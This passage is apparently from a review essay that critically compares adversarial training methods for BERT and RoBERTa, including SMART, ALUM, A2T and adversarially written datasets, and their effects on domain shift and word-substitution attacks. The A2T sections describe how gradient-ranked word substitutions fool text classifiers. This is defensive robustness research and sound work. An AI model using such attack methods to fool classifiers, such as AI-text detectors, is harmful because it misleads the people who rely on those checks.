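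*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALUM, which applies the label-free penalty during pretraining. BERT learns to recover masked words, but because several words often fit a gap equally well, Liu and colleagues thought it better to train for stable predictions than to require the original word under every perturbation. They pretrained BERT for 500,000 steps without the penalty and another 500,000 with it, using one round of gradient ascent to find each perturbation.

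SMART and ALUM use tiny perturbations, of at most $10^{-5}$ per coordinate. BERT Base has 768 coordinates per word piece, so no vector can move farther than $10^{-5}\sqrt{768}\approx0.0003$. Two random 768-coordinate vectors are about $0.02\sqrt{2\times768}\approx0.78$ apart if their coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.02, as is common in untrained BERT models. Pretraining changes these distances, but it would have to bring synonyms thousands of times closer together before such a perturbation could turn one into the other.

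An adversary that perturbs word embeddings is stronger than one that edits text only if the ball of allowed perturbations also contains the vectors of the substitute words. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding-based adversary as "strictly stronger" because it can make changes that no edit could produce. With a radius like SMART's, however, the model trains on slightly displaced copies of "good" and never on the vector of a substitute such as "creditable".

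### A bound on the loss in nearby domains

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, give a theoretical reason to expect better accuracy on new domains. Their argument requires a distance between two distributions of texts, for which they use the Wasserstein distance. Pair each text from one distribution with a text from the other so that partners are as close as possible. The distance summarises how far apart the partners are:

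$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_\pi \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\big[\|u-v\|_p^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of pairing the texts. As $p$ grows, the largest distance between paired texts dominates, and $W_\infty$ is that largest distance under the best pairing. If one domain has texts at 0 and 10 on a line and the other has texts at 1 and 12, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 12. The distances are 1 and 2, so $W_1$ is 1.5 and $W_\infty$ is 2.

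Let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$. Suppose that moving the $n$ training texts by up to $2r$ in every coordinate changes the loss by no more than $\eta$ on average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 2r}\big|\ell_\theta(x_i+\delta)-\ell_\theta(x_i)\big|\le\eta$$

Yi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-q$,

$$\Big|\sup_{W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\theta]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\theta(x_i)\Big|\le\eta+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log2+2\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

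$P_0$ is the distribution of the training texts, $M$ the largest possible loss, $d$ the number of input coordinates, and $D$ the largest distance between two inputs, summed over all coordinates. In words, if small perturbations barely change a model's loss on its training texts, and there are enough of those texts, then its loss on any distribution within distance $r$ of $P_0$ can't be much higher than its training loss. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the model.

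The main step of the proof connects this to adversarial training. To build the worst distribution within distance $r$, one moves each text to the worst point in its own ball:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\ell_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side. The square root accounts for having only $n$ texts instead of the whole distribution. It comes from dividing the space of inputs into cells no wider than $r$ and considering how well the training texts represent each cell. Yi and colleagues prove a similar bound for $W_2$, which allows a few texts to move far as long as most stay close.

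### Whether a change of genre is a small shift

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become vacuous when $r$ is large. Their example is a shift from photographs to cartoons, which changes most pixels and is too large for the theory to cover.

A change of genre in text looks more like the shift from photographs to cartoons than the addition of a little noise. Letters and telephone calls use different words, and replacing even one word typically moves an embedding much farther than these training methods do. The distance also depends on word order. "I think it rained" and "It rained, I think" mean the same thing but have different vectors at almost every position. Two genres can therefore be far apart in this space and still be equally easy to classify.

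The bound is also vacuous for very small $r$, because $r^2$ is in the denominator of the exponent. In one of their BERT experiments, Yi and colleagues allowed perturbations of 0.001 per coordinate, which corresponds to $r=0.0005$. A text of 128 word pieces has $d=128\times768=98{,}304$ coordinates. Even if $D$ were only 1, which is surely too low, the exponent would be about 8 million, and it would take more than $196{,}608^{8{,}000{,}000}$ training texts to bring the bound below the largest possible loss. For the $W_2$ version and the larger radius in their other BERT experiment, the same calculation gives more than $10^{47}$ texts. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about these BERT models on other genres or nearer domains. It gives a reason why adversarial training might help, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

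### BERT on eight domain shifts

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base with and without adversarial training and tested it on the domain pairs that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. They limited the perturbation either in overall length, to 1.0 (an $\ell_2$ ball), or in each coordinate separately, to 0.001 (an $\ell_\infty$ ball). Each cell gives the in-domain score and then the score on the new domain. The first four rows show correlations multiplied by 100, and the others show accuracies.

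| Training → new domain | Standard | $\ell_2$ ball | $\ell_\infty$ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image → video captions (MSRvid) | 98.38 / 89.52 | 97.81 / 90.61 | 96.39 / 90.09 |
| Video → image captions | 98.55 / 84.12 | 97.45 / 83.63 | 96.65 / 83.11 |
| Headlines → MSRpar news | 97.59 / 62.07 | 96.73 / 64.48 | 95.75 / 67.67 |
| MSRpar news → headlines | 97.55 / 75.58 | 97.33 / 75.27 | 97.55 / 76.12 |
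| SST-2 → IMDb | 93.57 / 90.06 | 93.57 / 91.50 | 93.92 / 91.32 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 94.36 / 87.00 | 94.88 / 88.53 | 94.68 / 88.07 |
| Telephone → letters | 83.01 / 82.45 | 83.16 / 83.76 | 82.90 / 84.07 |
| Telephone → face-to-face | 83.01 / 81.56 | 83.16 / 83.59 | 82.90 / 83.59 |

Scores on the new domain rise in six of the eight pairs with the $\ell_2$ ball and in seven with the $\ell_\infty$ ball. All four sentiment and NLI pairs improve, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. For SST-2 and IMDb, averaging the two directions cancels the difference in difficulty between the datasets. The average loss from changing domain is 5.4 points after standard training, 4.2 with the $\ell_2$ ball and 4.6 with the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

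The NLI results are the best evidence of a benefit specific to new domains. Accuracy on telephone conversations barely changes, while accuracy on letters and face-to-face talk rises by 1.3 to 2.0 points. However, Yi and colleagues give only one score per table cell and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

The generalization gap, which they treat as support for their theory, is less reliable here. For a model trained on video captions with the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the gap on image captions narrows from 14.43 to 13.54 points because both scores fall and the in-domain score falls further. In the opposite direction, the gap narrows by 2.56 points, of which 1.99 come from the lower in-domain score. The in-domain correlations also look suspiciously high. BERT Base scores 98.38 on image captions and 97.59 on headlines, while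 Hendrycks and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 91.3. Some of the in-domain test texts may have been in the training data, which would inflate the gaps but not affect the scores on new domains.

Adversarial training brought much larger gains in Yi and colleagues' experiments on images. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 71.0% with the $\ell_2$ ball and 73.8% with the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Noise changes each pixel slightly, so it resembles the small shifts in the theorem much more than a change of genre does. However, accuracy on images with altered contrast fell from 36.8% to under 20%. Increasing the radius raised average accuracy on corrupted images at first, then lowered it because accuracy on clean images fell.

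### Other genres, medical text and other languages

In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) aimed the perturbations at the mistakes a model makes most often. On MNLI, for example, BERT mistakes entailment or contradiction for neutral more often than the reverse. Their method keeps a running count of each type of error, samples a wrong label with probability proportional to its count, and perturbs the embeddings towards that label.

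MNLI has two development sets, one with the genres of the training data and one with other genres. Several papers report both for BERT Base with the same starting scores, so it is possible to compare the methods:

| Model | Training genres | Other genres |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, standard | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| FreeLB | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 86.0 |
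| Targeted adversarial training | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| Longer standard pretraining | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| ALUM pretraining | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT Large, standard | 86.3 | 86.2 |

Liu and colleagues included the model with longer standard pretraining because ALUM's steps take more time. Compared with that model, ALUM gains 0.8 points on the training genres and 1.3 on the others. FreeLB, virtual adversarial training and SMART also gain slightly more on the other genres than on the training genres, while targeted training gains slightly less. Most of the improvement therefore appears on both sets of genres. BERT Large with ordinary training improves accuracy by 1.8 points on both.

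Pereira and colleagues also tested BERT Base models trained on MNLI on four more distant datasets, without further training:

| Test set | Standard | FreeLB | Virtual adversarial training | Targeted adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 80.1 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| MedNLI (medical text) | 43.2 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| HANS (pairs built to defeat shallow cues) | 55.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 65.8 |

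On SNLI and SciTail, the gains are at most 1.5 points. On MedNLI they are 14 to 17 points, far more than in any of Yi and colleagues' experiments on text. The standard model was not much better than guessing on MedNLI, so a single poor training run could exaggerate the benefit. But all three adversarial methods improved on it, so the whole gain is unlikely to be an accident. The gains on HANS, which is not a natural domain, suggest that the models relied less on cues such as shared words.

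Pereira and colleagues trained a multilingual model, XLM-R, on English NLI examples and tested it in 15 languages. Targeted adversarial training raised average accuracy from 80.9% to 81.7%, with gains of 0.2 points in English and 1.3 in Urdu.

Liu and colleagues' biomedical results involve a different kind of domain change, because the models were first fine-tuned on labelled biomedical text and the domain was new only relative to the pretraining data. On three tasks that involve finding names in biomedical text, such as those of genes or diseases, ALUM pretraining on Wikipedia raised scores from 79.7 to 81.1, from 84.6 to 86.9 and from 75.7 to 76.5. The researchers don't report results on these tasks for the model with longer standard pretraining, which by itself brought nearly half of ALUM's gain on the SQuAD question-answering test.

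### Stability of BERT and RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Standard pretraining may already provide some of the stability that adversarial training aims for. Yi and colleagues compared BERT, RoBERTa and a network of the same structure with random parameters. They perturbed the embeddings of texts from two GLUE tasks by up to 0.001 per coordinate and measured how much the vectors in the last layer changed. The vectors changed most in the random network, less in BERT and least in RoBERTa.

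The researchers suggest that this may explain why RoBERTa does better than BERT on new domains. The order of the models fits that explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. The comparison also may not be entirely fair, because the same perturbation is relatively smaller for a model with larger embeddings. Yi and colleagues corrected for the size of the vectors in the last layer, but not for the size of the embeddings.

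The explanation also doesn't extend to word substitutions. RoBERTa was more vulnerable than BERT in 14 of the 24 comparisons by Yoo and Qi. They used fine-tuned models, unlike the ones discussed here, but stability under tiny changes to the embeddings evidently doesn't always carry over to changes of whole words.

### Regularization or resistance to attacks

Zhu, Yi, Liu, Pereira and their colleagues ran no experiments with word-substitution attacks. Liu and colleagues cite BERT's large drop in accuracy under TextFooler as a reason for their work, but they measure robustness on fixed test sets, including ANLI. On ANLI, BERT Base scored 50.1% after ALUM pretraining, compared with 47.8% after longer standard pretraining. For RoBERTa-Large, they claim a gain of 7.3 points, based on a score of 49.7% for the original model. But the scores Nie and colleagues published for the original model average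 55.7% across the three rounds, and ALUM's average 57.6%, so the gain is closer to 2 points.

Without fresh attacks, regularization could explain the better accuracy on new domains. A model that fits the peculiarities of its training texts less closely should do better on other texts, even if an attacker can still fool it by swapping in a synonym. *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats virtual adversarial training as one of a family of regularization methods that penalise differences between predictions on clean and noisy inputs. With a suitable penalty from this family, BERT Base did about as well as BERT Large on in-domain, adversarial and new-domain data.

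Measurements by Zhu and colleagues also suggest that higher accuracy doesn't have to come from greater stability. They searched for the perturbation that most raised the loss of RoBERTa-Large on three GLUE tasks:

| Task | Measure | Standard | Ordinary adversarial training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Median rise in loss | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| RTE | Score | 86.7 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
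| CoLA | Median rise in loss | 0.0006 | 0.0128 | 0.0001 |
| CoLA | Score | 69.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| MRPC | Median rise in loss | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |
| MRPC | Score | 91.7 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

Zhu and colleagues consider these results consistent with a link between stability and accuracy. FreeLB's results on RTE and CoLA fit that view. But ordinary adversarial training made the CoLA model about 20 times less stable, yet still raised its score. On MRPC, both methods made the model more stable but slightly lowered its score.

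Results on AdvGLUE, which includes word substitutions, are also mixed. SMART raised RoBERTa's average and lowered BERT's, and FreeLB hardly changed RoBERTa's. Because the gains on new domains are fairly consistent by contrast, regularization is the more likely explanation for them. A direct test would train models with either adversarial perturbations or random noise of the same size, then measure each model's accuracy on new domains and under a fresh word-substitution attack. If random noise helped just as much on new domains, the search for damaging perturbations would not be the cause of the gains.

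It is also unclear from these experiments how the effect changes with model size. FreeLB raised MNLI accuracy by 0.9 points for BERT Base and 0.4 for RoBERTa-Large, whereas ALUM's gain was slightly larger for RoBERTa-Large (0.7 points) than for RoBERTa-Base (0.5). All of these models have well under a billion parameters. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained much larger models, but they didn't perturb embeddings or test on other domains.

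## Training on attacked, filtered and adversarially written text

Training on attacked text shows the model actual word substitutions, which methods that perturb word embeddings do not. Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on texts altered by a word-substitution attack, then tested the models on other domains and under fresh attacks. The training protected well against the attack it used but much less against most others, and average accuracy on other domains hardly changed. Other researchers have added new sources of training data, filtered out easy examples, or paid people to write examples that fool a model. Some of these changes help on new domains, some help on adversarial text, and a few make performance worse.

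### Attacking the training texts

Yoo and Qi call their method A2T, short for "attacking to training". It attacks the model while the model is still learning and trains it to give the correct label anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\,L\big(f_\theta(A_\theta(x,y)),y\big)\Big]$$

$A_\theta(x,y)$ is the text produced by attacking the current model on $x$, and it keeps the label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ is 1, so altered and original texts count equally.

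A full search for substitutions can take hundreds of runs of the model for one long review, and must be repeated whenever the model changes. Yoo and Qi therefore attack only some of the data. They train the model for one ordinary pass over the training set, then make three more passes. Before each of these three, they shuffle the texts and attack them one by one until the number of successful examples reaches 20% of the training set's size. The model then trains on all the original texts and the altered ones. On IMDb, 20% gave a more robust model than the higher percentages they tried.

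They also made the attack itself cheaper. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes a run of the model for every word. A2T ranks them by the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding $e_i$:

$$I(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{e_i}L\big\|_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. A word with the gradient $(0.3,-0.5,0.1)$ has an importance of 0.9, and the attack tries to replace it before a word with the gradient $(0.1,0,-0.1)$, whose importance is 0.2. One forward and backward pass gives the gradients for every word. A2T also uses a smaller network to check that the sentence keeps its meaning. Attacking 1,000 IMDb reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. The gradient ranking requires access to the model's parameters, which someone training the model has.

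### Resistance to the same attack and to others

The table gives attack success rates against BERT after A2T training. The change from ordinary training, in points, is in brackets.

| Attack | IMDb | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 12.7 (−30.2) | 13.2 (−7.7) | 11.5 (−13.9) | 15.6 (−37.7) |
| Particle swarm | 16.5 (−27.3) | 73.2 (−8.4) | 26.4 (−13.9) | 89.1 (−3.0) |
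| TextFooler | 66.0 (−19.0) | 90.6 (−1.0) | 57.9 (+2.0) | 92.2 (−5.3) |
| PWWS | 70.9 (−16.6) | 80.4 (−1.7) | 65.4 (−2.5) | 97.5 (−1.0) |
| A2T-MLM | 61.7 (−14.9) | 33.2 (−4.5) | 42.5 (−4.6) | 76.7 (−1.2) |
| BAE | 46.7 (−13.8) | 51.5 (−1.1) | 34.4 (−3.4) | 75.9 (−0.8) |

Adversarial training cut the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 71% of its original value for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa, both on SNLI. On IMDb, the training also protected against every other attack tested. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to 32%, though it still misclassified most reviews under that attack. On SNLI, the training gave little protection against other attacks. A2T's success rate fell by 37.7 points, and no other attack's fell by more than 5.3.

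A2T has stricter limits than TextFooler, so the model never trains on many of the replacements that TextFooler allows. Some of these replacements change the correct label, especially in NLI. The 92.2% on SNLI therefore probably overstates how often TextFooler still causes real errors, though nobody has checked the labels of these texts.

After adversarial training, a model's accuracy on a fixed test set can overstate its robustness to new attacks. On Yelp, a BERT model trained with A2T correctly labelled 87% of the texts that TextFooler had used to fool an ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler was run against the trained model, it succeeded 57.9% of the time, slightly more often than against the ordinary one.

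Part of the improvement on IMDb comes from training on more varied text. Yoo and Qi trained another BERT, without using an attack, on reviews that they had translated into German and back. This lowered the success rate of the A2T attack from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the reduction that A2T training achieved. Training with SSMBA, which masks parts of a text and uses a pretrained model to fill them in, lowered it to 29.5%. Against the A2T-MLM attack on IMDb, the BERT trained with SSMBA did slightly better than the one trained with A2T.

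### Effects on other domains

Yoo and Qi also trained models with A2T-MLM, the variant that takes its replacements from a pretrained BERT. The table gives the change in accuracy on the new domain, in points, compared with ordinary training.

| Training → new domain | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → Yelp | +0.37 | −1.46 | +0.32 | +0.39 |
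| MR → Yelp | −2.15 | −5.28 | +0.03 | −0.49 |
| Yelp → IMDb | +0.93 | −3.30 | −0.08 | −1.50 |
| SNLI → MNLI | +0.45 | −2.41 | +0.22 | −2.84 |

With A2T, accuracy rises in six of the eight pairs, always by less than a point. BERT's accuracy when trained on MR and tested on Yelp falls from 90.60% to 88.45%, a larger change than any of the gains, and the average change across all eight pairs is 0.01 points. Part of that drop may be due to a baseline score that was high by chance, since back-translation and SSMBA also lowered BERT's accuracy on this pair, each by about 1.1 points. MR is also by far the smallest training set, with 8,500 sentences. Yoo and Qi ran each experiment three times but don't report how much the results varied, so the smaller differences may be noise.

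A2T also barely changed how much accuracy a model loses when it moves to a new domain. The loss, averaged over both directions between IMDb and Yelp, went from 4.9 to 4.7 points for BERT and from 3.2 to 3.4 for RoBERTa. In-domain accuracy rose slightly on all the sentiment datasets, so the modest gains on new domains look more like a general improvement in accuracy than a specific benefit under natural shift.

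A2T-MLM training lowers accuracy on the new domain in seven of the eight pairs, with an average drop of 2.1 points across all eight. It lowers in-domain accuracy in every case. Yoo and Qi suggest that the replacement words cause these drops. A masked language model predicts words that are likely in the context, but a likely word can completely change the meaning. If "the acting was superb" becomes "the acting was terrible" and keeps its positive label, the classifier learns from a mislabelled review.

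The in-domain results fit this explanation. Single words decide the label most often in NLI, and the losses are largest on SNLI. BERT loses 2.4 points there and RoBERTa loses 3.0, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 on the sentiment datasets. The pattern is less clear across domains, where BERT loses most when trained on MR and tested on Yelp. People would have to relabel a sample of the altered texts to confirm how many of the labels are wrong.

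Training on examples from one attack can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. After A2T-MLM training on Yelp, TextFooler's success rate against BERT rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. The success rate of the A2T-MLM attack itself fell from 47.1% to 27.9%, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed the increased vulnerability to TextFooler.

### More data, less data and debiasing

Gokhale and colleagues compared four ways of changing a model's training without attacking the model. They applied them to a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI for NLI and a BERT model trained on Natural Questions, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage.

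- Extra sources: they added MNLI for NLI, and five other datasets for question answering.
- Augmentation: they added randomly edited copies of the training texts, for example with synonyms or swapped words.
- Debiasing: they changed the training method so that the model gained less from learning shallow cues.
- Filtering: they discarded the 90% of examples that were easiest to solve with shallow cues. For question answering, these were examples that a model could answer from the passage without seeing the question.

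The scores below are accuracy for NLI and exact match with the correct answer for question answering. "Altered text" means in-domain test examples after six kinds of automatic edits, such as swapping characters or substituting synonyms. The last column is the in-domain score minus the altered-text score.

| Task | Training | In-domain | Other test sets | Altered text | Loss from alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
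| NLI | Ordinary | 89.60 | 61.74 | 79.65 | 9.95 |
| NLI | Extra source | 87.80 | 63.30 | 80.00 | 7.80 |
| NLI | Augmentation | 87.20 | 63.14 | 79.97 | 7.23 |
| NLI | Debiasing | 81.80 | 63.37 | 80.07 | 1.73 |
| NLI | Filtering | 62.60 | 65.75 | 64.25 | −1.65 |
| Questions | Ordinary | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 | 4.22 |
| Questions | Extra sources | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 | 4.09 |
| Questions | Augmentation | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 | 3.34 |
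| Questions | Debiasing | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 | 4.00 |
| Questions | Filtering | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 | 2.18 |

In question answering, training on extra sources raised the average score on other datasets by almost 10 points. These datasets include biomedical text, school textbooks and film plots, so the gain is good evidence that extra sources help under natural shift. The score on altered text rose by only 1.4 points, and the in-domain score rose by nearly as much, so the edits still lowered the score by almost as much as before.

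The edits lowered the ordinary model's score by only 4.2 points, which left little room for improvement. There was far more room on questions from other datasets, two thirds of which it answered wrongly. The edits also don't depend on the model, so this test measures average performance on altered text, not the worst case. Gokhale and colleagues separately ran an attack that searches for errors, and it needed about 12% more queries to fool the model trained on extra sources than to fool the ordinary model. They don't report how often the attack succeeded.

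Adding training sources doesn't always help as much as it did here. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. These classifiers lost accuracy on new benchmarks, where the topics and the language models that wrote the texts could differ from those in training, and training on several benchmarks together did not solve the problem.

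### What filtering did to the NLI model

Two comparisons on NLI, each misleading, make filtering appear to trade one kind of robustness for the other. Filtering gives the best average on other test sets (65.75, against 61.74 for ordinary training) and by far the worst accuracy on altered text (64.25, against 79.65).

The filtered model scores 62.6% on unaltered SNLI examples and slightly higher on altered ones. Filtering made the model much less accurate on SNLI, but these scores give no evidence that it became more sensitive to changes in wording. The search-based attack needed about as many queries to fool the filtered model (51.1) as the ordinary one (53.6).

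The better average on other test sets is not an improvement on new domains either. It combines ten scores from three collections: NLI Diagnostics, which tests particular linguistic phenomena; a set of stress tests, which add distractions and misspellings or require numerical reasoning; and HANS, whose sentence pairs test whether models rely on shallow cues. Without the three HANS scores, the filtered and ordinary models both average 68.4, and all five models fall between 68.4 and 68.7.

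The entire advantage of filtering thus comes from HANS. On two of its three parts, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%, which is still worse than random guessing. One would expect these gains from removing examples that reward shallow cues, but they don't show whether filtering helps on another genre or topic. Strangely, the filtered model also did as well as the others on the stress tests after losing 27 points on SNLI, and the paper doesn't explain why.

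In question answering, where the other test sets are closer to natural domains, filtering lowered the average from 32.91 to 21.38. The filter left only a tenth of the data, so the drop could come from which examples it removed or just from how many. Training on a random tenth would separate these two effects. Gokhale and colleagues made this comparison only for images of handwritten digits, where random subsets gave better accuracy on new datasets than filtered subsets of the same size.

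### A randomized study of questions written to fool a model

People can write more varied adversarial examples than a program that swaps words. But datasets of such examples usually differ from ordinary ones in many other ways, including the passages, the writers and their pay. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized study to remove these differences.

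Crowd workers were randomly assigned to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups drew on the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions per passage for the same base pay of $0.75. Workers in the first two groups could double this with a bonus of $0.15 for each question the model got wrong.

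The design also separates trying to fool a model from succeeding. If a worker wrote five questions about a passage and two fooled BERT, the researchers put those two in one training set, two random questions from the same adversarial group in a second, and two ordinary questions about the passage in a third. Each set has about 11,300 training questions.

They tested the resulting models on three adversarial datasets from earlier work and on 12 other question-answering datasets. Averaging their published scores for RoBERTa, in exact matches, gives:

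| Training questions | 3 adversarial test sets | 12 other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, random | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, successful only | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Original dataset (23,100 questions) | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original and ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Original and adversarial, random | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original and adversarial, successful only | 36.9 | 42.2 |

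Training on adversarial questions improves performance on other adversarial questions by 8 to 9 points but lowers it on the remaining datasets. The size of the loss depends heavily on which adversarial questions the training set includes. RoBERTa scores 1.3 points lower on the remaining datasets when trained on a random sample of everything the adversarial group wrote than when trained on ordinary questions. Training on only the successful questions increases the loss to 5.9 points, with no further improvement on the adversarial sets.

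BERT shows the same order on the 12 datasets, averaging 33.2 when trained on ordinary questions, 30.2 on random adversarial questions and 23.4 on adversarial questions that fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that writing questions against a model matters more than whether the questions fool it. The gains on adversarial tests fit that conclusion, but selecting the questions that fooled the model seems to cause most of the harm on the 12 datasets.

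Adding successful questions to the original data lowered RoBERTa's average on the 12 datasets from 46.6 to 42.2, even though it increased the training data by almost 50%. Adding the random adversarial sample improved results on the adversarial sets by about 10 points and left the average on the 12 datasets roughly unchanged.

These averages make adversarial training look a little better than it is, because one of the 12 datasets, DROP, is itself adversarial. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after training on the random adversarial questions and 24.4 after training on the ordinary ones. Without DROP, the loss from training on the random adversarial questions doubles from 1.3 to 2.6 points.

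This may be because workers could see whether BERT had answered correctly and so asked fewer questions of the kinds it handled well. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 103 and 182 of the random adversarial questions and 50 and 159 of the successful ones. Questions that required reasoning with numbers were also more common when workers wrote against BERT (18 of 100 random questions and 11 of 100 successful ones, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary ones), but not when they wrote against ELECTRA. A model trained on such a set gets practice on questions that were difficult for BERT in 2021 and less on ordinary questions, which most of the 12 datasets consist of.

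### Training on Adversarial NLI

Results for Adversarial NLI (ANLI) are more encouraging. Adding it to SNLI and MNLI did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on either, but this is a weak test because both datasets were still part of the training data. Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa on ANLI alone, which makes SNLI and MNLI new sources:

| Training data | Pairs | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
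| SNLI and MNLI | 943,000 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| ANLI only | 163,000 | 83.5 | 86.3 |

The model trained on ANLI does worse on both, as expected with less data from a different source. But 86.3% on MNLI is high for a model trained on none of MNLI's examples. By comparison, the RoBERTa that Yoo and Qi trained on 550,000 SNLI pairs reached 77.7% on MNLI. The two experiments may have used different sizes of RoBERTa, and SNLI's image captions are an unusually narrow source, so the comparison shows only that a model can learn more from ANLI than how to resist adversarial examples.

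The benefit of training on adversarially written text depends on what the writers chose to write about, as it did with the questions written against BERT. About a third of the examples in ANLI's first two rounds involve numbers or quantities. Including ANLI in the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a stress test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on antonyms and changed by less than a point on negation, misspellings and misleading word overlap.

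Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tested models on a wider range of sources in *WANLI*. They fine-tuned a large RoBERTa on MNLI, then repeated the training after replacing part of MNLI with either all of ANLI or NLI examples from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that was not written to fool models. Each training set had 393,000 pairs.

| Test set | MNLI only | Part replaced by ANLI | Part replaced by FEVER |
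|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (questions and sentences) | 52.7 | 68.7 | 56.7 |
| BIG-Bench (four reasoning tasks) | 64.7 | 72.3 | 58.4 |
| Winograd NLI (pronouns) | 56.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 |
| HANS | 78.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| NQ-NLI (Natural Questions) | 62.3 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 |

Training on ANLI improved five of the six scores, two of them by a lot. Many passages in both ANLI and QNLI come from Wikipedia, so familiarity with Wikipedia text could explain part of the improvement. FEVER is also based on Wikipedia, but training on it brought only a small gain on QNLI and lowered scores on four of the other sets, which suggests that familiarity is not the main explanation. Still, several of these test sets target specific linguistic skills, and none differs only in genre. Training on ANLI made almost no difference on NQ-NLI, which uses real questions.

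Adversarially written examples helped more on an adversarial test, but data made another way helped more on six other test sets. Liu and colleagues picked MNLI examples on which a model's predictions had wavered during training, had GPT-3 write new ones in the same pattern, and had people check, revise and label them. On all six sets, a RoBERTa trained only on these 103,000 pairs outscored one trained on both MNLI and the adversarially written ANLI. It reached 81.4% on QNLI and 85.2% on BIG-Bench. On ANLI, it scored 41.1%, compared with 32.4% for the model trained on MNLI alone and 54.6% for the one trained on both.

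### Twenty rounds instead of three

One objection to the question-answering study is that workers wrote against a fixed model. If the model improves after every round, the writers have to keep finding new weaknesses, and the data should eventually cover more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this idea in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) with 20 rounds of NLI examples. To make so many rounds practical, they used only ten passages. One group of workers wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after each round, another against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third without a model.

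The test used about 1,000 new examples that NLI researchers wrote about the same passages without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. By round 20, training against the changing model gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. This was 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies that ordinary data gave about 79% accuracy.

The improvement did not extend to new text. On HANS and MNLI's other genres, the models from all three groups performed about equally, and no better than the model they started from. The experiment used only ten passages, so this may not hold for a larger collection. But it suggests that adversarial writing can cover one set of passages more thoroughly without making the model better on other genres. Adversarial examples also cost about twice as much each, although Wallace and colleagues argue that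 they are worth the price.

### New domains and attacks at the same time

Most of these studies test a model on new domains and on adversarial text separately, but someone trying to evade a classifier may also write about a topic it wasn't trained on. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) combines the two tests for detectors of AI-written text. The researchers trained a detector with perturbations that changed during training, then tested it on new domains after a language model had paraphrased the AI-written texts to disguise them.

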